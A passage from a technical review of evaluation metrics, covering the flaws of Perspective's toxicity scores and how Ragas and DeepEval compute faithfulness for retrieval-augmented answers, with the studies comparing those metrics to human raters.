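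Perspective did much worse on individual outputs of the mild models. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people found far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest interventions most were false positives. This is roughly what the base-rate calculation for a score of 0.8 predicts, because a given score is wrong more often when toxic text is rarer. Identity terms made the problem worse. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

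Perspective scores and human ratings also differed on dialect. Welbl and colleagues prompted that filtered model with tweets in African-American English and in English typical of white Americans. Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 0.22 for the first group and 0.14 for the second. The average human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so the raters found no clear difference, though with only 100 continuations per group they could have missed a small one.

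Human ratings are an imperfect standard, since the raters' agreement was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. But random disagreement between raters would not explain why the false positives cluster around one word.

### The case against a borrowed standard

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and argue from them that researchers should never have relied on the service as they did and that a field should own its measuring instruments. Their complaint about unannounced updates is the best supported, since Pozzobon and colleagues showed the damage using identical texts. But that complaint is about missing version numbers. If Jigsaw had frozen the 2020 model, results would have stayed comparable, but the model would still have rated the Indonesian football club as toxic.

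They also object that a single company defined a contested concept. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave, but the instructions for raters accepted either one, so the training labels cover more than the definition does. Hartmann and colleagues question whether toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reader can leave one toxic discussion and stay on the platform.

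Researchers have used Perspective's toxicity score for concepts it was never meant to cover. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 against human labels of political incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. That result is little evidence about how well Perspective measures toxicity as Jigsaw defined it, but it is a reason to doubt that the score measures incivility. Language-model evaluation also stretches Jigsaw's definition, which covers comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. A continuation of 20 tokens, perhaps 15 words, is rarely part of a discussion.

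Perspective scores can also be circular, because developers used Perspective to filter training data or label examples and then graded the resulting models with it. A model that avoids text Perspective rates as toxic will score well, even where those ratings are wrong. Welbl and colleagues saw part of this danger and used a separate classifier to discard outputs, but they still filtered the training data with Perspective. In their experiment, the filtering reduced toxicity as people judged it, so the scores were not meaningless despite the circularity. However, the filtered models became worse at predicting text in general, which the toxicity score could not measure, and the decline was greater for African-American English than for white-aligned English.

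Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and their review of papers. They also note that Jigsaw published more about Perspective's failures than competitors did about their own tools, so the volume of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than those tools. In one evaluation on real-world data, Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still outperformed the academic models.

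### After 31 December 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason for the closure and offers no help with migration. Once the service stops, benchmarks that call it cannot score new models, and nobody can check the old scores. Software that depends on it will also need changes. For example, garak, a library for testing language models, has detectors that work only with a key to the live service.

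Benchmark maintainers who kept their models' outputs can rescore them all with another classifier, as Pozzobon and colleagues did with a later version of Perspective. The new scores are on a different scale, and the old ones cannot be converted to it. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which lets researchers compare a new classifier with the old one on the same texts. They advise against using these scores as a standard for new work, for which they prefer human labels or open classifiers with fixed versions.

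None of the existing replacements meets their requirements for both a fixed version and a clearly stated construct:

- Detoxify is an open classifier, so users can keep one version. Its training data come from Jigsaw's public competitions, it covers seven languages, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 categories. Users call it by a name that always refers to the latest model, so its scores can change in the same way Perspective's did.
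- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take their definition of harm from a written policy in the prompt. This makes the definition visible, but two teams with different policies are measuring different things.

Hartmann and colleagues judged these tools by their documentation, without testing them. Advice to users has not been based on validation either. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend general language models as a substitute because they are flexible and cheaper. A GitHub user asked which threshold to use with the classifiers from Unitary, the maker of Detoxify, mentioning Perspective's 0.7, and was told that 0.7 sounded like a good starting point. But a threshold chosen for one classifier can let through a very different share of toxic texts when used with another.

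A team that switches can run a small version of Welbl and colleagues' test on its own outputs, provided people also read texts with low scores. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 10,000 outputs and raters find that half of those are toxic. If 1% of the other 9,900 are toxic too, the classifier has caught 50 toxic outputs and missed 99, a sensitivity of 34%. Raters who read only the flagged outputs would miss all 99, and a random sample of 100 unflagged outputs would contain no toxic text about a third of the time.

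## Ragas faithfulness: the share of claims the context supports

Whether a RAG system has made something up depends on the passages it retrieved, and Ragas faithfulness checks the answer against those passages. ROUGE, which compares an answer with a reference, and Perspective, which scores a text on its own, do not use the passages and so cannot detect made-up content. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced faithfulness for developers who have no reference answers.

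### From an answer to a score

Es and colleagues call an answer faithful if its claims follow from the context. The metric uses a judge model twice:

1. The judge model receives the question and the answer, and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short claims.
2. It then receives the context and the list of claims. For each claim, it writes a brief explanation and a verdict, yes or no, on whether the context supports it.

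The score is

F = V / S

where S is the number of claims and V is the number that received a yes.

In an example on Ragas' documentation page *Faithfulness*, the context gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Germany and his date of birth as 14 March 1879. A system answers that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The judge model extracts one claim about the place and one about the date, and the context supports only the first, so F is 0.5. The score would be the same if the context gave no date at all, because the judge answers "no" both for claims the context contradicts and for claims it doesn't mention. DeepEval's metric treats these two cases differently.

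The score also depends on how finely the judge model divides the answer. The same answer would score 0 if the model kept Einstein's place and date of birth together as one claim, and 0.67 if it made "Einstein was a person" a separate claim. The original extraction prompt specifies only "one or more statements from each sentence" and gives a worked example, so the model largely determines the size of a claim.

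Ragas also offers a version that replaces the judge model in the second step with a small classifier trained to detect hallucinations. Producing the verdicts then takes less compute, but a language model still has to extract the claims.

### Two limits of the formula

Faithfulness measures agreement with the context, not truth. Suppose the shop from the headphones example shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 but leaves the old page in its document store. An outdated answer copied from that page would score 1.0, and the correct answer, "14 days", would score 0.

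A developer therefore can't use the metric to check whether the system retrieves the right documents. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, measured retrieval quality and Ragas faithfulness for 113 configurations of a RAG system and found a correlation of −0.01 between them. When they enlarged one system's document collection from 25,000 to 200,000 documents, its retrieval got worse and the share of its answers that exactly matched a reference fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. Its faithfulness rose slightly, from 0.767 to 0.793. The changes in answers amount to only a few questions, but they illustrate how a system can become less useful without a drop in its faithfulness score.

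Faithfulness is also limited because it weights every claim equally. Suppose a medical assistant's answer makes twenty claims. The context supports nineteen, and the other gives ten times the proper dose. The answer scores 0.95, while the answer about headphones, with its one unsupported remark about free postage, scores 0.5. A developer who reads the lowest-scoring answers first would see the headphones answer long before the one with the overdose.

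Averaging over many answers also hides how the invented claims are distributed. If 100 answers have twenty claims each, an average of 0.95 could mean that five answers are entirely invented and the other 95 have no invented claims, or that every answer contains one invented claim. A team that cares about how many users see an invented fact can count the answers with at least one "no", which takes no extra calls to the judge model.

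That count has its own drawback, because long answers have more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being unsupported, an answer with two claims is fully supported 94% of the time (0.97²) and an answer with twenty claims only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). The expected faithfulness score is 0.97 in both cases.

Levy and colleagues found that detailed answers scored lower than shorter ones. They had a model answer 50 questions from the same passages in three styles. Short answers averaged 40 tokens and scored 0.823, answers with no length instruction averaged 62 tokens and scored 0.862, and detailed answers averaged 249 tokens and scored 0.644. Levy and colleagues attribute the detailed answers' low score to the larger number of claims they contain, and those answers scored highest after a statistical correction for length. But making more claims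 does not by itself lower the share that the context supports. More likely, a model asked for detail runs out of material in the passages and adds facts from memory. In that case the low score is correct, and the correction removes part of what the metric is supposed to measure.

### Fifty Wikipedia pages

The original evidence for Ragas faithfulness comes from WikiEval, a dataset that Es and colleagues built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. For each page, ChatGPT wrote a question that the page's introduction could answer. It then answered the question twice, once with the introduction and once without it. Two annotators judged which answer was more faithful to the page. They agreed in about 95% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

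Ragas scored both answers, with gpt-3.5-turbo as its judge model. Its accuracy, the share of cases in which the higher-scoring answer was the one the annotators preferred, was 0.95. Asking ChatGPT directly for a faithfulness score from 0 to 10 gave an accuracy of 0.72, and asking it to pick the better answer gave 0.54, barely above chance.

With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.95 runs from about 0.85 to 0.98. This is enough to show that splitting an answer into claims worked better than the two simpler prompts with this model, but Ragas's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%.

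The figure is also slightly odd, since 95% of 50 is 47.5. Counting ties as half a point or averaging several runs would explain it. The paper mentions ties only for the 0-to-10 baseline, where they were broken at random. Ties matter for Ragas because many answers contain only a few claims, and two answers whose claims all pass both score exactly 1.0.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Zeval*, repeated the WikiEval test with newer judge models and counted ties in three ways. The table shows some of their results. TruLens is another evaluation library, and RAG-Zeval is their own evaluator, a small model trained to rank answers by how well a text supports them.

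| Evaluator and judge model | Ties count as correct | Ties count as half | Ties count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas, GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Ragas, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TruLens, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| RAG-Zeval | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With GPT-4o, Ragas ranked about 45 of the 50 pairs correctly, tied four and got one wrong. The rule for scoring ties can also reverse a comparison between metrics. TruLens beats ROUGE-L if ties count as correct but loses by a wide margin if they count as wrong. A metric that gave every answer the same score would get 1.00 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

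ROUGE-L, which only matches words, did as well as Ragas with GPT-4o under the strictest rule, and better than Ragas with Llama. The task is easy because of how the pairs were made. ChatGPT wrote one answer without the Wikipedia text, and because it had no training data on events after its cutoff, it could only guess or decline to answer. The other answer drew on the text and so shares its words. Developers, however, usually want to compare two answers that a system wrote from the same passages, where one answer may contain a small error.

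WikiEval also tests only rankings, not scores. The annotators chose between answers and never counted supported claims, so the dataset has no human score to compare with a Ragas score of, say, 0.8. The test supports using Ragas to distinguish answers based on a text from answers written without it, but provides no evidence for any particular threshold.

### Finding rare unsupported claims

Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the verdicts on single claims. In *ragR*, they rewrote four Ragas metrics for the programming language R and compared them with two human annotators. They asked 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers from five retrieved passages and also served as the judge model. The annotators worked independently and did not see the model's verdicts.

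Besides faithfulness, the study covered context precision (whether useful passages rank near the top), context recall (whether the passages support each claim in the reference answer) and answer relevance (how well the answer addresses the question). The table gives ranges across the three documents.

| Metric | Items judged | Raw agreement, ragR with people | Kappa, ragR with people | Kappa between the two people |
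|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context precision | 450 | 0.81–0.88 | 0.59–0.72 | 0.89–0.93 |
| Context recall | 130 | 0.82–0.99 | −0.03–0.83 | 0.00–0.88 |
| Faithfulness | 383 | 0.90–0.93 | −0.01–0.30 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Answer relevance | 90 | 0.80–0.90 | −0.07–0.00 | 0.79 (one document) |

Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement as strong to very strong for all four metrics. For faithfulness, they rely on raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, which was 0.89 to 0.93. They attribute the low kappa to the small number of unsupported claims. But kappa between the two annotators was 0.60 or more on the same claims, so people could find the unsupported ones. Sensitivity is a more useful measure here.

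The paper doesn't report the underlying counts, but only one set of whole numbers fits its published coefficients. Both annotators marked the same 17 of the 383 claims as unsupported, and ragR flagged four of these: two of five for the anatomy textbook, none of seven for the policy brief and two of five for *Alice*. Its sensitivity was therefore 24%, with a confidence interval from about 10% to 47%. The only claim ragR flagged in the policy brief was one that neither annotator had marked. Across all three documents, ragR agreed with the annotators 91.5% of the time, less often than a metric that never flagged anything, which would have agreed 93.3% of the time.

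Of the other metrics, context precision has the strongest evidence, because useful and useless passages were both common. For answer relevance, the annotators gave every answer full marks on two of the documents, which makes kappa 0 however good the metric is. All the questions were answerable, so the study included few bad answers.

The results may not fully apply to Ragas itself, because the R package has its own code and a stronger judge model might find more of the unsupported claims. The study may also have missed errors, because the annotators judged claims that ragR had already extracted. If the judge model dropped a claim or changed its meaning during extraction, the annotators' judgments would not show it.

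### Scores for whole answers

In October 2026, Levy and colleagues published a more favourable result for the Python version of Ragas with GPT-5.1 as the judge model. Two people experienced in evaluating RAG systems read 50 answers to questions from three public datasets, together with the retrieved passages, and each scored every answer's faithfulness between 0 and 1. The Ragas scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with one person's scores and 0.77 with the other's. The correlation between the two people's scores was 0.96.

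With 50 answers, the confidence interval around the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.72 to 0.90, well above zero. The correlation is less useful for setting a threshold. When the paper converts the scores into passes and failures, kappa between Ragas and the first expert is 0.92, but the cutoff is 0.5, so this shows only that they agree on whether about half of an answer has support. Few teams would release a medical assistant using that cutoff. A threshold near 0.9 requires closer agreement, and Ragas came within 0.1 of the first expert's score for only 54% of the answers, compared with 80% for the second expert.

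Ragas was also worse at ordering the answers than the Pearson correlation suggests. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of answers and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores, was 0.46 and 0.40 between Ragas and each of the two experts, and 0.67 between the experts. A few answers that everyone agrees are very poor can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the order of the good ones is uncertain.

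Levy and colleagues also checked whether other models would give the same scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 answers on a five-step scale, using the instructions the human experts had received. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with the Ragas scores, and kappa at the 0.5 cut was 0.35. The averages were similar, 0.70 for Opus and 0.73 for Ragas, so the two mostly disagreed about which answers were bad, not how many. In a smaller check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 scored 80 answers, and 66% of their scores were within 0.1 of each other. No person scored the 220 answers, so there is no way to tell whether Opus or Ragas was right when they differed.

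The paper therefore treats the level of a score as approximate and relies on Ragas only to rank systems that are far apart. A further test supports this caution. Two language models compared answers from 12 similar configurations in pairs, and the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.36 with the ranking by Ragas. With 12 configurations, this is consistent with no relationship. The pairs were chosen to be close, and the models declared 79% of them ties. If a developer changes one component and faithfulness rises from 0.80 to 0.82, the rise is therefore very weak evidence that the change helped.

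### When the documents lack the answer

Developers often tell a RAG system to state when the documents do not cover a question, but Ragas can lower its score for doing so. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a pilot with three-part questions, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The reference material often covered only one or two parts. A good answer uses the material for those parts and makes no claim about the rest.

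Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand and judged that 15 contained at least one unsupported claim. He then ran Ragas with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge model and counted any score below 1 as a warning. Ragas scored all 20 responses below 1, so it matched 15 of his labels, the same as a rule that flags everything, and kappa is 0. No other threshold separated the 15 responses from the other five. A judge prompt he wrote for this task matched 19 of his 20 labels.

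Ragas counted harmless advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and the sentence "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Mohammadi does not regard this as a flaw, since the metric is meant to check whether a response stays within its context. That view is generous, because a claim is supported under the definition if it follows from the context, and a correct sum follows from the figures in it. Similarly, a statement that the material lacks something is true if the material does lack it. Counting either as unsupported is a mistake by the judge model, or at least a stricter standard than the definition requires.

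Other judge models make the opposite mistake. In an example from Li and colleagues, an answer says the reference text does not mention the launch price of the PlayStation 3. The text does give the price, but their evaluator, before training, marked the claim as supported. The R study avoided the problem by leaving out questions the documents could not answer. Rehman and colleagues point out that a plain "I don't know" contains no factual claim to check, which would make the formula 0 divided by 0.

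The pilot is small, and one person wrote the cases, the rules and the labels. It also shows a risk in comparing systems with a single judge model, although this part used Mohammadi's own prompt, not Ragas. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, its own answers handled 10 percentage points more of the question parts correctly than those of Llama 3.1 8B (confidence interval 1 to 19). When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, Haiku was 2 points behind (interval −11 to 8). Sonnet found more added claims in both sets of answers, but the increase was larger for Haiku's (from 25% to 56% of the parts the material covered) than for Llama's (from 26% to 41%). Haiku may have been lenient towards its own writing, but the two models also write differently, and the pilot can't separate these explanations.

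### Why the tests disagree

Much of the difference between these results comes from how hard the task was. In WikiEval, one answer in each pair was written without access to the text. In the October study, the metric scored whole answers that ranged from very poor to perfect, and that range makes a high correlation easier to achieve. In the R study, the metric judged each claim in answers that were nearly all good, and it missed most of what the annotators had found. A metric can be good at recognizing mostly invented answers but bad at finding a single invented claim in a good answer. The judge models also differed, from gpt-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.1, so none of these comparisons isolates a single cause.

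The studies also used different standards for what counts as supported, and people do not agree on one without detailed instructions. Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025), in *MEMERAG*, found this while building a dataset at Amazon for testing judge models. In a pilot, three annotators labelled the sentences of ten English answers as supported or as containing one of several kinds of error. Agreement was very low, and with fewer categories it was still only 0.45, measured by AC1. The team then wrote a flow chart that took annotators through a fixed series of questions, and AC1 rose to 0.81.

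The team changed the labels as well as the instructions. It added an option for sentences that are "challenging to determine" and separated the basic decision from the type of error, so the improvement can't be attributed to the flow chart alone. But it does show that human faithfulness labels depend on the annotation procedure. In the finished dataset of 2,322 sentences in five languages, AC1 for the basic decision, measured on a small sample, was between 0.84 and 0.93. For the detailed reasons it was only 0.18 to 0.63, so annotators who agreed that a sentence was unsupported often disagreed about why.

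Some of the hard cases are sentences that slightly overstate the source. In Mohammadi's pilot, the material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, and a model answered that "the score needed is 6.5". A strict reader would call this unsupported, while a lenient one would call it a paraphrase. At first, the kappa between his labels and his judge model's was 0.89. After he introduced a separate label for correct answers with an added claim, kappa on a new sample fell to 0.45. On rereading, he found that five of the twelve disagreements were his own errors.

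Judge models most often miss changes that shift the meaning of a sentence, for instance by making a claim sound more certain. On the French part of the Amazon dataset, GPT-4o mini recognized 27% of the sentences with such shifts and 68% of those that added new information. Llama 3.2 90B recognized 17% and 33%. These percentages do not apply to Ragas, because the judges used prompts that Cruz Blandón and colleagues wrote and judged sentences instead of extracted claims. However, the task is the same as in Ragas's second step.

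Standards differ even for the simplest case, an answer that says the information is missing. One Hindi answer in the dataset states that the passages mention no gas for treating cancer, and the annotators labelled it as supported because it follows logically from the passages. In the November pilot, Ragas scored "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A system that often declines to answer would therefore look faithful by the annotators' standard but not by Ragas's.

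A developer can reduce this problem by putting the standard into the judge model's prompt. With the original Ragas prompt, the judge is asked only whether the context supports each statement. When Cruz Blandón and colleagues added their annotators' criteria to a similarly brief prompt, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy rose from 59.7% to 71.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, so guessing would give 50%. The best combination of model and prompt they tried reached 72.6%.

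## DeepEval faithfulness: the share of claims the context does not contradict

Like the Ragas metric of the same name, DeepEval's faithfulness metric has a judge model divide an answer into claims, but DeepEval's documentation defines a claim as truthful if it contradicts no fact in the retrieved passages. The score is the number of truthful claims divided by the total number of claims. A claim that the passages don't mention therefore passes unless a developer turns on penalize_ambiguous_claims, which is off by default.

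The FAQ on the same page describes the opposite rule. According to the FAQ, the metric rewards only supported claims, and "a real-world truth absent from the retrieved text still counts as unfaithful". The scoring formula shows that this is wrong for the default settings. eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, breaks the calculation into four steps:

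1. The judge model extracts factual statements, called truths, from the context.
2. It extracts the claims from the answer.
3. It labels each claim "yes" if it is consistent with the context, "no" if the context directly contradicts it, and "idk" (I don't know) if the context has no relevant information.
4. The library computes the score from the labels.

If S is the number of claims, C the number of "no" labels and U the number of "idk" labels, the two versions of the score are

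default: F = (S − C) / S

with the option on: F = (S − C − U) / S

The FAQ is therefore correct only when the option is on. An older page from Confident AI, which develops DeepEval, was clearer on this point and described the metric as "more concerned with contradictions".

### Ten claims, three scores

Suppose the shop's assistant gives a longer answer about returning headphones that makes ten claims. The passages support four, contradict one and don't mention the other five. The table compares this answer with three others, assuming the judge model labels every claim correctly.

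| Supported | Unmentioned | Contradicted | Ragas rule | DeepEval default | DeepEval, option on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The Ragas rule scores the assistant's answer the same as one with six contradicted claims, while DeepEval's default scores it the same as one with nine supported claims. A developer who wants to tell all four answers apart needs the separate counts. DeepEval can print the labels needed to compute them.

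The case in the last row of the table has occurred in practice. A system that eyanpen was evaluating answered a question about how a 5G network sets up a data session. The retriever had found only tables of contents from the technical standards, yet the answer described the duties of several network components in detail. The judge model labelled all 20 claims "idk". The score was 1.00, with the explanation that the answer "fully aligns with the retrieval context". With the option on, the same labels give 0. DeepEval's strict mode would also have passed this answer, because it fails only answers that score below 1.

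The metric can also miss a contradiction if the judge model doesn't extract the relevant truth from the context. Developers can limit the number of truths extracted, in which case the judge model keeps those it rates most important. If the 30-day return period is not among them, the answer "60 days" contradicts none of the extracted truths and passes. There is no limit by default, but the judge model may still overlook a fact.

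Turning the option on creates the opposite problem. In another of eyanpen's examples, the passages described step by step how the network components work together, and the answer summarized this as close cooperation in which each component is indispensable. The judge model labelled the summary "idk", which lowers the score when the option is on. eyanpen blames a prompt that requires literal matches. The label is partly defensible, though, because a list of steps does not establish that every component is indispensable. One example can't show how often fair summaries lose points.

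### 250 biomedical questions, with and without passages

The default rule can reward a system for retrieving nothing. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for medical questions, plus a sixth condition in which the system answered without any passages. The experiment used 250 questions drawn at random from a version of BioASQ, a benchmark with questions by biomedical experts, and 40,181 passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. Each retrieval method found ten passages per question, and GPT-4o mini wrote an answer from them. GPT-4o mini was also the judge model in DeepEval 1.4.9, which was already an old version when the experiment ran in March 2026.

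Dense search compares the embeddings of the question and the passages, and hybrid search adds keyword matching. Reranking fetches 30 passages and has a second model pick the best ten. Multi-query search also tries three rewordings of the question, and diverse selection avoids passages that resemble ones already chosen. The composite is the plain average of the four metrics.

| Retrieval method | Context precision | Context recall | Faithfulness (95% interval) | Answer relevancy | Composite |
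|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 (0.875–0.918) | 0.695 | 0.822 |
| Hybrid | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 (0.870–0.914) | 0.696 | 0.820 |
| Reranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 (0.879–0.922) | 0.701 | 0.827 |
| Multi-query | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 (0.876–0.917) | 0.680 | 0.772 |
| Diverse selection | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 (0.871–0.913) | 0.658 | 0.787 |
| No passages | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.978 (0.965–0.990) | 0.287 | 0.316 |

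The system without passages has the highest faithfulness score, and its interval does not overlap any of the others. Bal and Puhan call the result an artefact of the metric's definition, because an answer can't contradict a context that doesn't exist. The score should therefore have been exactly 1, so the missing 0.022 probably comes from mistaken verdicts.

Refusals may also have contributed, since a refusal contradicts nothing in the context. Bal and Puhan kept the prompt template constant, and it told the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the passages fell short. Refusals would also explain the low answer relevancy, which they attribute to the limits of the model's medical knowledge. A model that followed the prompt would have refused when the passages fell short, even if it knew the answer. Bal and Puhan describe the answers as generic biomedical text but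 do not report how many were refusals.

The artefact also inflates the composite score of the system without passages. More than three quarters of that system's 0.316 comes from faithfulness. If claims the context does not mention had failed, its faithfulness would have been close to 0 and its composite about 0.07. Faithfulness hardly varies among the five retrieval methods, so it mostly adds noise to their composite scores. Reranking beats dense search by 0.005 on the composite, and about a quarter of that lead comes from a difference in faithfulness that is much smaller than the margin of error.

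Bal and Puhan also conclude from the uniformly high scores that their prompt suppresses hallucination whichever method supplies the passages. The metric can't support that conclusion, because it also counts facts that the model adds from memory as faithful. They did not test a different prompt either. Taken literally, a score of 0.90 means that on average a tenth of an answer's claims contradict the passages, which is a lot for a medical system. Nobody read the answers to check whether these were real contradictions or errors by the judge model.

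The problem also affects systems that retrieve some context. Suppose a team keeps an answer fixed and removes passages from the context one at a time. Each removal can turn a supported or contradicted claim into an unmentioned one, but not the reverse. If the judge model makes no mistakes, the Ragas score cannot rise and DeepEval's default score cannot fall. The effect is harder to see in practice because changing the retriever usually changes the answers too. In the biomedical study, diverse selection found less of the necessary information than dense search did (context recall 0.775 against 0.887), but faithfulness was practically identical.

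### Agreement with human raters

In a comparison on news summaries, DeepEval faithfulness agreed with expert ratings much less than Ragas did. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge model to score 172 summaries that experts had rated for consistency with the original article. The Spearman correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.676 for Ragas (interval 0.571 to 0.762) and 0.395 for DeepEval (0.251 to 0.525).

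The direction of this result is plausible because people who check a summary against an article usually mark down an added fact, even if nothing in the article contradicts it, while DeepEval doesn't penalize it by default. But Meshkov did not report a run with penalize_ambiguous_claims switched on, which would have tested this explanation. His paper also describes DeepEval's verdicts as "Fully", "Partially" and "Not", which doesn't match the labels that eyanpen found, so it is unclear which rule produced the scores. He was promoting his own scoring method, although that gave him no obvious reason to favor Ragas over DeepEval.

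On 198 chatbot replies that people had rated for how well they fit the conversation, the correlation with the human ratings was −0.052 for DeepEval, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.171 for Ragas. This is weaker evidence against DeepEval's metric, because a reply can fit a conversation without making any factual claim. DeepEval's scores were still closer to the human ratings on average, with a mean error of 0.367 against 0.516 for Ragas. A metric can get a lower error by giving most replies a score near the human average, without separating good replies from bad ones.

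### The hallucination metric

DeepEval's separate hallucination metric is intended for documents that a developer has selected and trusts, while faithfulness uses whatever the retriever found. DeepEval's *Hallucination* explains that the judge model compares the whole answer with each document and looks for contradictions. The score is the share of documents that the answer does not contradict.

The metric counts documents instead of claims, so irrelevant documents raise the score. The answer "60 days" scores 0 if the return policy is the only document, but 0.9 if the developer adds nine documents about other products. The number of errors does not affect the score as long as they all contradict the same document. The invented remark about free postage, which most people would call a hallucination, does not lower the score.

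The direction of the score has also reversed. In older documentation, Confident AI divided the number of *contradicted* documents by the total, so lower was better. An answer that contradicts one of four documents used to score 0.25 and now scores 0.75. The change appears to date from version 4.2.0 in August 2026. DeepEval's changelog for the year, *2026* (2026), lists a breaking change for that version but leaves the entry blank. According to a September entry, higher scores are now better for some metrics.

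A team that upgrades without noticing the change could end up with a useless threshold. An output used to pass if its score was at or below the threshold, a rule that HexDocs' *Hallucination Metric* documents for a version written in Elixir. Now it passes if its score is at or above the threshold. If a team had set a strict limit of 0.1 and kept it, an answer that contradicts three of four documents would now score 0.25 and pass. But unlike Perspective's users, DeepEval's users can see which version they have and stay on it.

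### Two more ways to compute faithfulness

In September 2026, DeepEval added experimental support for Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev answers questions about data in a form that software can use directly. DeepEval's documentation describes two modes that use Jev, and both produce a score named faithfulness.

In "hybrid" mode, a language model still extracts the claims, but Jev answers one yes/no question about each. A claim counts as truthful if Jev's probability of "yes" is above 0.65, as contradictory if it is below 0.35, and as borderline in between. The documentation doesn't give the wording of the question, which affects claims the passages don't mention. Such a claim should get a "no" if the question is whether the passages support it, but a "yes" if the question is whether the passages don't contradict it. If a call to Jev fails, the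 language model judges the claim instead, so a single score can mix verdicts from two judges.

In "system_one" mode, there are no separate claims. Jev receives the answer and the passages and judges whether every claim has support (a), whether no claim contradicts the passages (b), and how much of the answer the passages back (c). Each result is a value between 0 and 1, and the score is

F = (2a + b + c) / 4

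Three quarters of the weight therefore goes to support, which the default mode ignores. If Jev is certain and correct, the ten-claim answer gets 0 for a, 0 for b and about 0.4 for c, so it scores 0.1, against 0.9 in the default mode. The original headphones answer, with one supported and one unmentioned claim, falls from 1.0 to about 0.38. Long answers are penalized most. With 19 supported claims and one unmentioned claim, a is still 0, and the score is 0.49.

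The hallucination metric has the same two modes. An answer that contradicts one of four documents scores 0.75 by default and about 0.19 in "system_one" mode. One command changes the mode for every metric that does not specify its own, so a team can change what its scores mean without editing its tests. The documentation pages for the two metrics include no data on agreement with human raters in either mode.

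### When unmentioned claims are welcome

A contradiction rule suits systems that are meant to contribute background knowledge. Meshkov gives the example of a customer-service assistant that tells a customer to restart the router, check the cables and look at the account balance, although the support documents do not mention the balance. The Ragas rule gives this answer 0.67 and DeepEval's default gives it 1.0. Meshkov thinks an expert would give it 0.8 to 0.9, but he did not ask one. A tutoring system often has to define terms that the textbook does not, and a rule that requires every claim to be supported by the context would penalize each definition. In Mohammadi's pilot, Ragas marked down harmless advice and arithmetic because the context did not support them.

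Contradictions are also worth checking separately, because the system had the relevant information and still got the answer wrong. By checking only for contradictions, a developer can find these errors without sorting through many harmless additions.

This argument depends on the additions being mostly true, which the metric does not check. It gives a correct definition and an invented refund policy the same score if the context contradicts neither. The metric is also least useful when retrieval fails, as in the 5G example, which is when the context leaves the most gaps for a model to fill from memory. For a medical or legal assistant, these weaknesses outweigh the convenience of letting background knowledge pass.

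Other developers treat unsupported claims differently. The software company DataRobot designed a benchmark to count a true answer as a hallucination if it is absent from the context. The library axion, from ax-foundry, lets users set separate penalties for claims without evidence and for contradicted claims. For legal, medical and financial uses, ax-foundry recommends a strict mode that penalizes both equally. In July 2026, DeepEval added a metric that checks whether each cited passage directly supports its claim. That metric would have suited the biomedical study, whose prompt required a numbered citation for every claim.

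## Ragas answer relevancy: guessing the question from the answer

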